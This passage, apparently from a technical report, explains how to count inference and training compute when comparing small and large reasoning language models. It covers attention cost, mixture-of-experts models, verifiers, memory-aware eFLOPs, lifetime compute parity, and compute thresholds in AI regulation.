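attention FLOPs per new token ≈ 4 × n_layer × d_attn × c

The online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* derives the cost from the same two products in its chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. The formula from Kaplan and colleagues has a 2 instead of the 4, which is correct as an average over a full context because the average token attends to only half of it. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (Bian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a 2, but applies it to a token at a fixed position and omits the blending of values, so it counts only half the cost.

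Over a chain of T tokens, c averages T/2, so the total attention compute is 2 × n_layer × d_attn × T². Doubling the chain length therefore quadruples the attention compute. The example pair can use the dimensions of two models from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 32 query heads each, and Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 64 query heads each. Each head has 128 numbers, so d_attn is 4,096 for the smaller model and 8,192 for the larger one.

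| Tokens written | Small model, parameters | Small model, attention | Attention's share, small model | Attention's share, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.0 × 10¹² | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2% | 1% |
| 4,000 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹² | 13% | 6% |
| 16,000 | 1.28 × 10¹⁴ | 0.75 × 10¹⁴ | 37% | 21% |
| 32,000 | 2.56 × 10¹⁴ | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 54% | 34% |

With attention included and no prompt, the small model uses as much compute on about 3,560 tokens as the large model uses on 500, whereas the simple rule gives 4,000. The difference between the two counts grows with length. 16,000 tokens from the small model equal about 3,000 from the large one with attention included, but 2,000 by the simple rule.

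The simple rule thus favors small models that think for a long time, because their chains are longer and attention is a larger share of their compute at any given length. The large model has eight times the parameters of the small one, but its number of layers times its attention width is only 3.6 times as large. With the 1,000-token prompt, the correction lowers the chain length at which the small model matches the large model's compute from 11,000 tokens to about 8,200.

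The correction is smaller for some newer designs. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 as using full attention in only one layer of four. In OLMo3, the other layers attend only within a window of 4,096 tokens. If the small example model used OLMo3's arrangement, attention over 16,000 tokens would take about 0.44 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, a little over half the figure in the table. Qwen3.5 replaces the windowed layers with recurrent ones, whose compute per token doesn't grow with the context. Comparing an older model with a newer one therefore requires each model's own attention formula.

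### Active parameters in mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight reasoning models that look very different in size but both use four experts per layer for each token.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Ratio |
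|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 20.9 billion | 116.8 billion | 5.6 |
| Active parameters | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion | 1.4 |
| Experts per layer | 32 | 128 | 4 |
| Layers | 24 | 36 | 1.5 |
| Size of the stored model | 12.8 GiB | 60.8 GiB | 4.8 |

Based on active parameters, gpt-oss-20b uses the same compute as gpt-oss-120b when it writes about 1.4 times as many tokens. Using total parameters instead would allow it 5.6 times as many tokens, and so nearly four times the larger model's compute. These figures exclude training compute. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, almost ten times as many as for gpt-oss-20b.

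A model with more total parameters can need less compute per token than a smaller one. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model studied in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. By the 2N rule, it needs less compute per token than the dense 4-billion-parameter model in the example pair.

Using fewer active parameters doesn't reduce attention compute, so attention makes up a larger share of the total unless the developer also changes the attention layers. OpenAI did this in the gpt-oss models, where every other layer attends to only the last 128 tokens. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b generates more than 20,000 thinking tokens on average. A chain of 20,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs for the parameters and another 0.4 × 10¹⁴ for attention. The attention compute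 would double if every layer used full attention.

### Samples, verifiers and cached prompts

Many systems produce an answer by generating several attempts and choosing among them. The count should then include everything the system has to run to deliver the answer that the researcher scores, including the attempts it throws away. For m attempts of T tokens each, after a shared prompt of P tokens,

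C_answer ≈ 2N × (P + mT) + 2 × n_layer × d_attn × (P² + 2mPT + mT²) + 2N_r × (P + mT)

The last term is the compute a learned verifier with N_r parameters uses to read every attempt, excluding the verifier's attention. The prompt appears only once in the first term because all the attempts can use its cached keys and values. Each attempt still has to attend to the prompt, so PT is multiplied by m in the middle term.

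Several short chains require less attention compute than one long chain with the same total number of tokens. The small example model uses 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs for four attempts of 4,000 tokens each, compared with 2.0 × 10¹⁴ for a single chain of 16,000. Two studies that both report "16,000 tokens per question" could therefore differ by more than a third in compute.

A verifier can use more compute than the model it checks. Eight 500-token attempts from the small model use about as much compute as one 500-token answer from the large model. Checking them with a 7-billion-parameter verifier raises the total to 2.75 times that amount. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, needs no verifier and adds almost no compute.

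*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares Llemma models with 7 and 34 billion parameters on mathematics problems, sampling many solutions and ranking them with a reward model. It reports that the smaller model needed about half as many FLOPs as the larger one to reach comparable accuracy. Every experiment used the same 34-billion-parameter reward model, but the totals seem to leave out its compute. The published figures imply 3.9 × 10¹² FLOPs per sample for the smaller model and 1.9 × 10¹³ for the larger, a ratio of 4.8, almost exactly the ratio of their sizes. Including the compute the reward model used to read the solutions would lower that ratio to about 1.7, and the smaller model would then need roughly one and a half times the larger model's compute for the same accuracy.

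The count excludes judge models that researchers use only for grading, because they help measure the system but aren't part of it. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* used such a model to read the last 20 tokens of a response when a program couldn't find the answer. Similarly, the total in a safety study includes a filter that screens requests in the deployed product, but not the judge that labels responses as harmful.

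The compute to count for a prompt depends on whether it is cached. An operator who puts the same instructions before every request can process them once and keep the keys and values for later requests. Each answer's share is then the compute for processing the prompt once, divided by the number of requests, plus the compute that answer uses to attend to the prompt. For the example pair with a 1,000-token prompt, parity is at about 8,200 tokens if each request processes the prompt afresh and at about 3,500 if the prompt is already in the cache. Each figure is correct for some deployments, so a study has to specify which one it assumes. Jailbreak prompts usually differ from one attempt to the next, so only the part they share, such as the operator's instructions, can come from the cache.

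OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss to remove the reasoning in earlier turns of a conversation before the next turn. Those thinking tokens use compute when the model generates them but not as context in later turns, so a researcher who treats the full transcript as the prompt for every later turn will overcount the compute.

### Equal FLOPs, unequal time

Reading and writing a token each take 2N FLOPs, but writing takes far longer. In *Inference Arithmetic*, a worked example with a 69-billion-parameter model, reading a 1,024-token prompt takes 36.6 milliseconds and one step of writing takes 12.75, so three steps take slightly longer than reading the whole prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, but it must write the answer one token at a time and fetch the parameters and the KV cache from memory at every step. *What is your GPU*, from the research institute imec,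 explains that writing speed almost always depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data.

Serving many users at once reduces parameter reads per token, because each step fetches the parameters once and produces a token for every user. It doesn't reduce KV cache reads per token, because each user has a different cache. If the example pair has eight key-value heads per layer, as the two Qwen3 models do, and stores each cached number in two bytes, the small model reads 1.2 terabytes of cache while writing 4,000 tokens, and the large model reads 0.03 terabytes while writing 500. The small model therefore reads 36 times as much cache for nearly the same number of FLOPs.

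Models with equal parameter counts can run at different speeds. Bian and colleagues designed a 3-billion-parameter model that produced up to 42% more tokens per second than Llama-3.2-3B. Their model was slightly slower, however, at the smallest batch size on a newer chip with different serving software. They also found that Qwen2.5-1.5B ran faster than Qwen3-0.6B, which has fewer than half the parameters.

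Energy is a separate quantity from compute, because moving data takes power and a chip draws power while it waits. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) compares gpt-oss-20b with two dense models of 32 and 34 billion parameters on a single H100, and measures latency, throughput, peak memory and joules per thousand tokens separately. The gpt-oss models also store their experts at low precision, 4.25 bits per parameter, which reduces memory traffic but leaves the FLOP count unchanged.

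#### A cost measure that includes memory

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, combine computation and memory traffic into one figure, which they call eFLOPs, or equivalent FLOPs:

eFLOPs = FLOPs + I × (memory traffic)

I is the number of operations the chip could perform in the time it takes to fetch one unit of data. The estimate assumes many simultaneous users, so it counts only the KV cache as memory traffic, not the parameters. Each new token requires another read of the whole cache, so the memory term grows with the square of the length, like the attention term, but with a much larger multiplier.

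The effect on the example pair is large. At 300 operations per byte, a round figure for recent chips, the small model uses 3.9 × 10¹⁴ eFLOPs for its 4,000 tokens, about nine times the 4.2 × 10¹³ that the large model uses for its 500. To match the large model's compute, the small one would have to stop after about 1,200 tokens.

Sadhukhan and colleagues applied the measure to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME problems and a sample of 50 programming problems, varying the limit on length. When they ranked the models by FLOPs, every size was the best choice over some range of compute budgets. By eFLOPs, the 14-billion-parameter model was best over most of the range, although the 4-billion-parameter model did about as well on the 2024 AIME problems up to an accuracy of about 40%. Below 14 billion parameters, extra compute was better used on a larger model than on longer thinking,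 and only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models benefited from chains of more than 10,000 tokens. Long chains from small models compare less well by eFLOPs because the measure includes a term that grows as the square of length. By the parameter count, 8,000 tokens from the 14-billion-parameter model take about as much compute as 24,000 from the 4-billion-parameter one, but with the squared term they take as much as only 9,000.

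Among the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the best size was 7 billion parameters, so the 14-billion threshold doesn't hold for all models. The 7-billion model needs 1.75 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens and the 14-billion model needs 6 GB, so doubling the parameters more than triples the cache. In Qwen3, doubling the parameters increases the cache by only about 18%. The best size therefore depends on the design of the attention layers as well as the number of parameters.

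On a personal computer with a single user, fetching the parameters can take most of the time, and Sadhukhan and colleagues accept that smaller models may then be the better choice. In the example pair, each model would fetch about 32 terabytes of parameters for its answer, so 4,000 tokens from the small model still roughly match 500 from the large one. Sparse attention, in which each new token reads only selected parts of the cache, also made the smaller Qwen3 models competitive again. Newer models that use full attention in only one layer of four should also shift the comparison toward smaller models.

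With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the average length was only 14,000–16,000, so using the limit would overstate the compute. The average isn't enough either, because attention compute grows with the square of length. Two chains of 1,000 and 15,000 tokens average 8,000, but together they need 77% more attention compute than two chains of 8,000. The team therefore also estimated the average of the squared lengths. A safety study should log the length of every response for the same reason.

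#### A more detailed FLOP count

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, published six months after *Kinetics*, takes a different approach and counts only arithmetic operations. It calls its estimate "KV-aware" because the formula assumes a KV cache, so that the model processes each token once, not because it measures memory. The formula adds up the work of the attention projections, the feed-forward blocks or active experts, the attention itself and the output vocabulary. It has a separate term for Mamba layers, whose compute grows only in proportion to length.

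In the study's estimates for three representative models, attention accounts for about 12% of FLOPs at 4,000 tokens, 35% at 16,000 and over 50% at 32,000, close to the figures for the small example model. The formula is less accurate for some models. It assumes that attention width equals hidden width, the length of the vectors that pass between layers. Qwen3-4B has a hidden width of 2,560 but an attention width of 4,096, so the formula leaves out more than a third of that model's attention FLOPs. The formula also has no term for windowed layers, so it overestimates attention in gpt-oss-20b by about 40%.

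A larger problem may affect the compute estimate for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* lists 128 experts per layer with an inner width of 6,144 each, which would imply more than 200 billion parameters in a model that has 30 billion. If those values went into the formula, the estimate is about five times too high. Correcting such an error would strengthen the study's finding that mixture-of-experts models gave the best accuracy for their compute, but it would change how this model compares with gpt-oss-20b, whose listed values are consistent with its size.

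The study also reports that small models with long chains can rival much larger ones at lower compute, whereas *Kinetics* warns that researchers overestimate small models. Both can be right because the first counts operations and the second mainly counts reading the cache. FLOPs better measure how much computation went into a decision to refuse, because they don't depend on the chip or the number of other users. eFLOPs or measured chip time are better for working out which system an operator could afford to run.

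### Closed models

These formulas can't be used for most commercial models, because their developers don't disclose the active parameter count, the number of layers or the attention design. Some providers also hide the chain of thought or show only a summary, though they may still report the number of hidden tokens and bill for them.

Token counts are enough to compare a closed model with itself. If a researcher runs one model at low and high effort, the parameter count N cancels out, and the ratio of high-effort to low-effort tokens gives a low estimate of the compute ratio, because attention uses more compute per token in longer responses. The count must include hidden thinking, since two effort settings with very different compute can produce visible answers of the same length. Even a count that includes hidden thinking may omit attempts that the provider generated and discarded, or a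 verifier that ran in the background.

Token counts alone can't establish that two different models used equal compute. A 4,000-token response could use less compute than a 500-token one, or many times more, depending on the sizes of the two models, which are unknown. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph may take 10% more tokens in one model than in another.

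Price is an imperfect substitute for a model's size because it also reflects many other things. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models the cost per token as the time per token multiplied by the number of chips and divided by the number of requests they serve together. A provider can lower that cost by serving more requests at once and accepting slower responses, without changing the FLOPs per token. Profit margins, discounts for cached prompts and competition also affect the price, so it can change even when the model's size doesn't.

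Price is a good measure of what a customer or an attacker pays, and a study can fairly compare closed models at equal spending if it says so and dates the prices. A claim of equal compute needs open weights or a disclosed architecture. If a study must include a closed model, the researcher can give a range for its compute instead of a single figure. If the model might have anywhere from 20 to 100 billion active parameters, its compute per answer is uncertain by a factor of five before counting attention. A difference in refusal rates that holds only at one end of that range doesn't establish a difference at equal compute.

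## Combining training and inference into one total

If a model gives Q answers, its lifetime compute is

C_life = 6ND + C_RL + Q × C_answer

where C_RL is the compute for reinforcement learning and C_answer is the compute for an average answer, about 2NT without the prompt and attention. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effect of growing inference compute on governance depends on whether developers use it to serve customers or to train models inside the lab. The equation needs the same distinction. Writing rollouts and generating synthetic training data are forms of inference, but they belong with training, and only answers given after release belong in the last term.

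Two models reach lifetime parity when their totals are equal. Let G be the training gap, meaning the large model's pretraining and RL compute minus the small model's. With S for the small model and L for the large one, solving for the small model's thinking length gives

T_S = (N_L / N_S) × T_L + G / (2 × N_S × Q)

The first term is the length at per-answer parity, which is 4,000 tokens for the example pair. The second divides the training gap among all the answers. If both models train on 100 billion rollout tokens with the basic RL recipe, the gap is 2.54 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The small model could write about 318 trillion tokens with that much compute. Spread over 10 billion answers, those tokens add 31,800 to each, for a total of about 35,800 tokens per answer.

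### The exchange rate of Snell and colleagues

Snell and colleagues derived a simpler version of this result for their 2024 comparison. They started with a model of N parameters, pretrained on D tokens, that would write D_inf tokens after release. A developer who multiplies the parameters by M and keeps the same training text multiplies both pretraining and inference compute by M. Alternatively, the developer can keep the small model and multiply only its inference compute, by some factor f. The two options use the same total when

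6ND + f × 2N × D_inf = M × (6ND + 2N × D_inf)

Subtracting 6ND from both sides and dividing by 2N × D_inf gives

f = M + 3(M − 1) × D / D_inf = M + 3(M − 1) / R

Here R is the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, D_inf / D. (In the RL formulas above, R stood for the number of rollout tokens.) The 3 is the ratio of training to inference compute per token.

The larger model had about 14 times the parameters, and they tested three values of R. The small model could use about 258 times its original inference compute at R = 0.16, 63 times at R = 0.79, and 16 times at R = 22. The lowest value resembles a project where a model generates some data to improve itself, and the highest resembles a heavily used product. Their finding that a small model could outperform one 14 times larger therefore depended partly on how many tokens they assumed the models would write after release.

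As R grows, f approaches M, and matching lifetime compute becomes the same as matching compute per answer. As R approaches zero, f grows without limit. R is based on the number of tokens that the large model would write, or that the small model would write without extra thinking. Calculating R from the small model's lengthened output would make f too low.

The formula has no RL term, which made little difference for the models of 2024. If both models train on the same number of rollout tokens, D_RL, at 8N FLOPs each, the factor becomes

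f = M + (M − 1) × (3 + 4 × D_RL / D) / R

For the example pair at 10 billion answers, M is 8 and R is one third. Without RL, the small model can use 35,500 tokens per answer, and the 100 billion rollout tokens raise that to about 35,800. If RL instead used as much compute as pretraining, the figure would be 67,000. But if the developer gave both models equal RL FLOPs instead of equal rollout tokens, the figure would stay at 35,500, because RL would add nothing to the gap in training compute. As RL grows, the choice between equal tokens and equal FLOPs can therefore matter as much to lifetime parity as the amount of pretraining.

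The total counts a FLOP of RL and a FLOP of pretraining equally, but they can improve a model by different amounts. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, divided fixed amounts of compute between the two stages in small models trained to play chess. When they scored a 20-million-parameter model on a single attempt at each puzzle, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. When they gave models 16 attempts, more pretraining was often better. Two models with the same lifetime compute can therefore perform differently because one developer divided the training compute badly.

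### How many answers?

The table applies the equation to the example pair at five deployment volumes, assuming the large model uses 500 tokens per answer. The third column adds attention compute for answers, using the Qwen3 dimensions from the previous section, and keeps the training gap the same.

| Answers over the model's lifetime | Small model's tokens per answer, 2N rule | With attention | Small model's compute per answer, as a multiple of the large model's |
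|---|---|---|---|
| 5,385 | 59 billion | 40 million | 15 million |
| 1 billion | 322,000 | 81,000 | 80 |
| 10 billion | 35,800 | 20,400 | 8.9 |
| 100 billion | 7,200 | 5,900 | 1.8 |
| 1 trillion | 4,300 | 3,800 | 1.1 |

The first row shows the result of treating a benchmark as the whole deployment. Ri and colleagues used 5,385 prompts to test for jailbreaks and over-refusal. Under the 2N rule, lifetime parity over those prompts would let the small model write 59 billion tokens for each one. At 100 tokens a second, a single answer would take almost 19 years. Counting attention compute lowers the figure to 40 million tokens, which is still too many to use in an experiment. A study that claims lifetime parity therefore has to state a deployment volume that doesn't come from the test set.

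Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a statement by OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. At 500 tokens per answer, that would be 73 billion answers a year. A year at that volume would put lifetime parity for the small model at about 8,400 tokens under the 2N rule. Altman's figure is old and covers all of OpenAI's models, so it is only a rough guide to the scale of a very popular service at the time. A specialized model might answer a thousandth as many requests.

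The equation also gives the volume at which a given thinking length stops saving compute. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, calculate this break-even volume by dividing the difference in training compute by the difference in serving compute per token. In the case they mainly discuss, a developer trains a small model for longer than usual and makes up the extra compute by using less on each answer, so the small model is the better choice above the break-even volume. A small model that thinks for a long time is instead the better choice below that volume, because it takes less compute to train and more to run. If the small example model writes 16,000 tokens per answer, each answer takes 9.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs more than the large model's. The small model then uses less compute in total until about 26 billion answers, and more after that.

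Developers don't know in advance how many answers a model will serve. Zhao and Ren show that average demand is enough to calculate the expected difference in cost, but not the chance that a particular choice will save money. Suppose there is a 90% chance that demand will be 5 billion answers and a 10% chance that it will be 500 billion. Average demand is 54.5 billion, so the large model is cheaper on average, yet the small model has a 90% chance of being cheaper. A developer who could not afford the rare bad outcome would give more weight to the average or the worst case than to that 90% chance.

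Zhao and Ren's calculation also requires the two models to be equally good. Lifetime parity only makes their compute equal, leaving the researcher to measure how the models differ. But it assumes both models receive the same number of requests, which is questionable if users prefer better answers or dislike waiting for longer ones.

### Where charging for inference came from

The practice of adding inference to the training budget goes back to an extension of the Chinchilla scaling law. That law predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size and the amount of training text:

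L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other constants are fitted to hundreds of training runs. The Chinchilla study fixed the training compute and looked for the N and D that gave the lowest loss. The result was the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which does not account for what happens after training.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the model that reached it with the lowest value of

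6N × D_tr + 2N × D_inf

where D_tr is the number of training tokens and D_inf the number of tokens, both read and written, over the model's lifetime. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs, or 17% of the total. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%.

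In this calculation, a smaller model makes up for its size by training longer, not by thinking longer as the small model in the example pair does. Sardana and colleagues assumed that models of equal quality would process the same number of tokens, so the developer could not choose the length of an answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) criticizes such studies more generally for minimizing pretraining loss instead of optimizing task performance, and for leaving out the gains from using more compute at inference.

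The benefit of very long training is also less certain than the formula suggests. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters and found that loss kept falling even at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters. But a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra text would help. They trained the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the rest on at most 1,000, so the small example model's ratio of 3,750 is in a range they tested only at the smallest size.

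Their paper also shows that total FLOPs can be a misleading measure of cost. Training typically uses 40–60% of a chip's peak speed, while generating text can use as little as 1%. For 2 trillion inference tokens, they calculated that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model needed only 1.3% more total FLOPs than the compute-optimal model of equal quality, but cost 36% more than the cheapest model of that quality.

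At their utilization rates of 50% for training and 1% for generation, a FLOP of generation costs 50 times as much as a FLOP of training if an hour on a chip costs the same in both cases. The savings from training the smaller model in the example pair therefore pay for far fewer tokens. At 10 billion answers, equal lifetime spending would allow the small model about 4,600 tokens per answer, compared with 35,800 under equal lifetime compute. A provider that serves many users at once would achieve more than 1% utilization, so the allowance for a real service probably lies between these two figures. Equal lifetime compute doesn't imply equal lifetime cost, and researchers need to specify which one they are claiming.

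### One budget or two

Lifetime parity allows compute to move freely between training and inference, so compute saved on a smaller model's pretraining can pay for longer answers. A study can also set separate limits for training and inference. Roberts and colleagues describe their method as optimizing a model under a total compute budget, but their equations impose two constraints:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

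Here k is the number of attempts the model makes at each problem. C_inf is the compute for each token position, summed over all k attempts, not the compute for everything the model will ever write. In one calculation, C_inf is 140 billion FLOPs, roughly one forward pass through a 70-billion-parameter model. With the same compute per token position, a 7-billion-parameter model could make ten attempts.

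With separate limits, unused training compute can't be transferred to inference, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate the number of answers. For the example pair, equal separate limits would mean training the small model on 120 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion and holding it to 4,000 tokens per answer. A summed budget would keep its training at 15 trillion tokens and let it write nine times as many tokens. A researcher could call both arrangements "matched total compute" despite these differences.

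Separate budgets are more realistic for a developer with a fixed period on a training cluster and a strict limit on how long each answer can take. They also suit experiments on training choices, because the inference budget stays the same when forecasts of demand change. But a developer can't use them to decide whether to move chips between training and inference, because that requires a single total and an expected inference volume. Roberts and colleagues' method, Train-to-Test scaling, favors small models trained for much longer than usual, but that result depends on both limits being set in advance.

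### Choosing the right parity

Equal compute per answer is still the right comparison for an operator choosing between two finished models. If the models were matched on lifetime compute over 10 billion answers, the operator would use almost nine times as much compute per answer on the small example model as on the large one, while the developer would benefit from the compute saved in training.

A developer planning a model family needs the lifetime total because size, training length and thinking length are all still undecided. Epoch AI argues that a developer who can trade training compute for inference compute should use roughly similar amounts of each. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training cuts the inference needed for the same performance tenfold, the lab can use 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. More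 generally, if β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the total is lowest when training makes up α / (α + β) of it. The large example model would use equal amounts of compute for training and inference at about 91 billion answers. A developer expecting far fewer answers has reason to consider a less heavily trained model that thinks for longer, as long as the same tradeoff holds over that range.

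Regulators generally limit training compute because they can apply the limit before a model's release. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The EU's AI Act, as noted earlier, leans towards a similarly broad count. If the threshold were based on lifetime compute instead, the large example model would cross 10²⁶ FLOPs after about 3 trillion answers, even if the model itself had not changed.

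A training threshold ignores what a model can do with more thinking. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) includes inference among the loopholes. A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and require approval above 10²². Under this proposal, a developer could train the small model in the example pair with approval but could not train the large one, even though the two use equal compute per answer.

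In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined how far extra thinking can make up for less training. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million inference tokens to match a score that the models with more training reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in FLOPs may be smaller still if the models with less training also have fewer active parameters. Replacing training with extra thinking therefore takes somewhat less inference compute than the article suggests.

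The article nevertheless concludes that training thresholds remain useful, because scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens and models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. This supports keeping the thresholds, but the data combine models from many developers, so differences in training methods may explain part of the pattern. A regulator could also require developers to test a model at its longest practical thinking length, where a small model is most likely to perform better than its training compute suggests.

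Equal training compute is a poor control for a researcher trying to isolate the effect of model size, because the models would then differ in training text, which could affect what each one refuses. Lifetime parity has a similar problem, since the assumed number of customers would determine the thinking length. The same small model would get 35,800 tokens in one study and 4,300 in another, and any effect of thinking length on refusals would look like an effect of size. It is better to use models of different sizes trained on the same text and report that the larger one used more training compute. Measuring both models at several thinking lengths then lets readers compare them at equal tokens or at equal compute per answer.

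### Does sunk training compute count?

An economist might object that including pretraining in a lifetime total is an example of the sunk-cost fallacy. Once a developer has trained both models, no later decision can recover that compute, so a rational choice between them should depend only on future compute. On this view, the only sensible comparison is at equal compute per answer.

The objection is right about the choice between two finished models, whose training compute is already spent, so lifetime parity is the wrong comparison for most users. But developers train new models regularly, and before each training run, that compute has not yet been spent. A developer who ignored training compute at that point would always favor the model that needed the least compute to run, however much it took to train.

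Often only one of the models already exists, so only the other would require further training compute. Suppose a developer has the large example model and is considering training the small one to replace it. Training the small model would take 3.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, while answering 10 billion requests with the large model would take only 3.2 × 10²³. At that volume, the small model could not save compute even if its answers took none. At 100 billion requests, it would save compute only if it wrote fewer than about 3,550 tokens per answer, which is below the length at which the two models use equal compute per answer.

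The objection also doesn't apply when the question is why two models behave differently, because sunk compute shaped their parameters even if it is irrelevant to a purchase. If the large example model resists more jailbreaks than the small one at equal compute per answer, the eightfold difference in pretraining compute is still a possible explanation.

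## What small models gain from longer thinking at equal compute

The small example model can write 4,000 tokens with the compute the large one uses to write 500. Whether it answers as well as the large model depends on the task and on how it uses the extra tokens. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and other problems with checkable answers, not from refusals.

### Why written steps can replace parameters

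A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it writes something. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that researchers call this limit depth, and that even the most advanced models can't solve a complex problem in a single step. A reasoning model gets around the limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back for the next step. With the dimensions of the two Qwen3 models, the small example model can use up to 144,000 layers in sequence over 4,000 tokens, while the large one can use 32,000 over 500 tokens. The small model therefore gets up to 4.5 times as many sequential layers for the same compute, although each layer is narrower and does less.

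Longer thinking helps most when a problem breaks down into steps the small model can already do. Its reliability at each step still matters a great deal. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time, but only 36% of the time if its per-step accuracy is 95%. The model can use some of its extra tokens to check and correct earlier steps.

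Extra reasoning steps can't supply a fact that the model never learned and can't work out from what it knows. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics for their 2024 experiments partly because they expected extra computation at inference time to help most when a model already had the basic knowledge and the main difficulty was drawing conclusions from it.

Longer thinking also fails when the small model almost never finds a right answer. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

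pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The small example model can make eight 500-token attempts with the compute the large model uses for one. If the small model solves a problem 20% of the time, eight attempts raise its chance of at least one right answer to 83%. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts raise the chance to only 0.8%, far below the 10% chance of a large model that succeeds one time in ten. This calculation doesn't strictly apply to a single long chain, whose later parts build on earlier ones, but the chain still has to reach a workable approach.

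### The first matched comparisons

Snell and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 high-school competition questions from the MATH dataset. They fine-tuned the model either to revise its own answers or to act as a verifier that scores each step of a solution. A model 14 times larger answered each question once. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the small model answered them correctly.

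Extra inference was generally the better use of compute on the three easiest groups of questions, and sometimes on the fourth, especially when the model was assumed to get light use after release. Pretraining did better on the harder questions or under heavy use, and extra inference brought very little benefit on the hardest group. Snell and colleagues concluded that pretraining and inference compute are not interchangeable one for one.

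The paper's compute comparison leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question, about eight times the small model's largest allowance. The paper suggests that a real system could reuse these samples to find its answer, but that would still far exceed the allowance. The comparison with the larger model also sorted questions by difficulty using the known correct answers, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

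Wu and colleagues found that the best model size depends on the inference budget. They had Pythia models answer grade-school mathematics questions many times and choose an answer by weighted vote. Small models were best at budgets of 2⁴¹ and 2⁴⁴ FLOPs, but their accuracy then levelled off and larger models overtook them. On the harder MATH problems, Llemma-7B stayed ahead of Llemma-34B until it had written 128 solutions per problem. However, the compute totals seem to omit the reward model's compute.

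They also proved that majority voting has a ceiling. As the number of samples grows, its accuracy converges to the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer, counting every line of reasoning that leads to it, is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With enough samples, at least one will almost certainly be right, but the vote will almost certainly go to the wrong answer. More samples help here only if the system has another way to recognize the right answer.

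### Can a 3-billion-parameter model beat one with 405 billion?

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) report the most striking results in favor of small models. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same 500 MATH problems and on the 30 harder problems of AIME24. The small models could usually make up to 256 attempts per problem. They either wrote complete solutions for a verifier to rank, or worked step by step while the verifier chose which partial solutions to continue. The much larger models wrote a single chain of thought.

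| Model | Method | MATH score | AIME24 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Search, budget of 512 | 72.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Search | 75.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Single chain | 71.4 | 23.3 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7 billion | Single chain | 92.4 | 63.3 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7 billion | Search | 95.2 | 83.3 |
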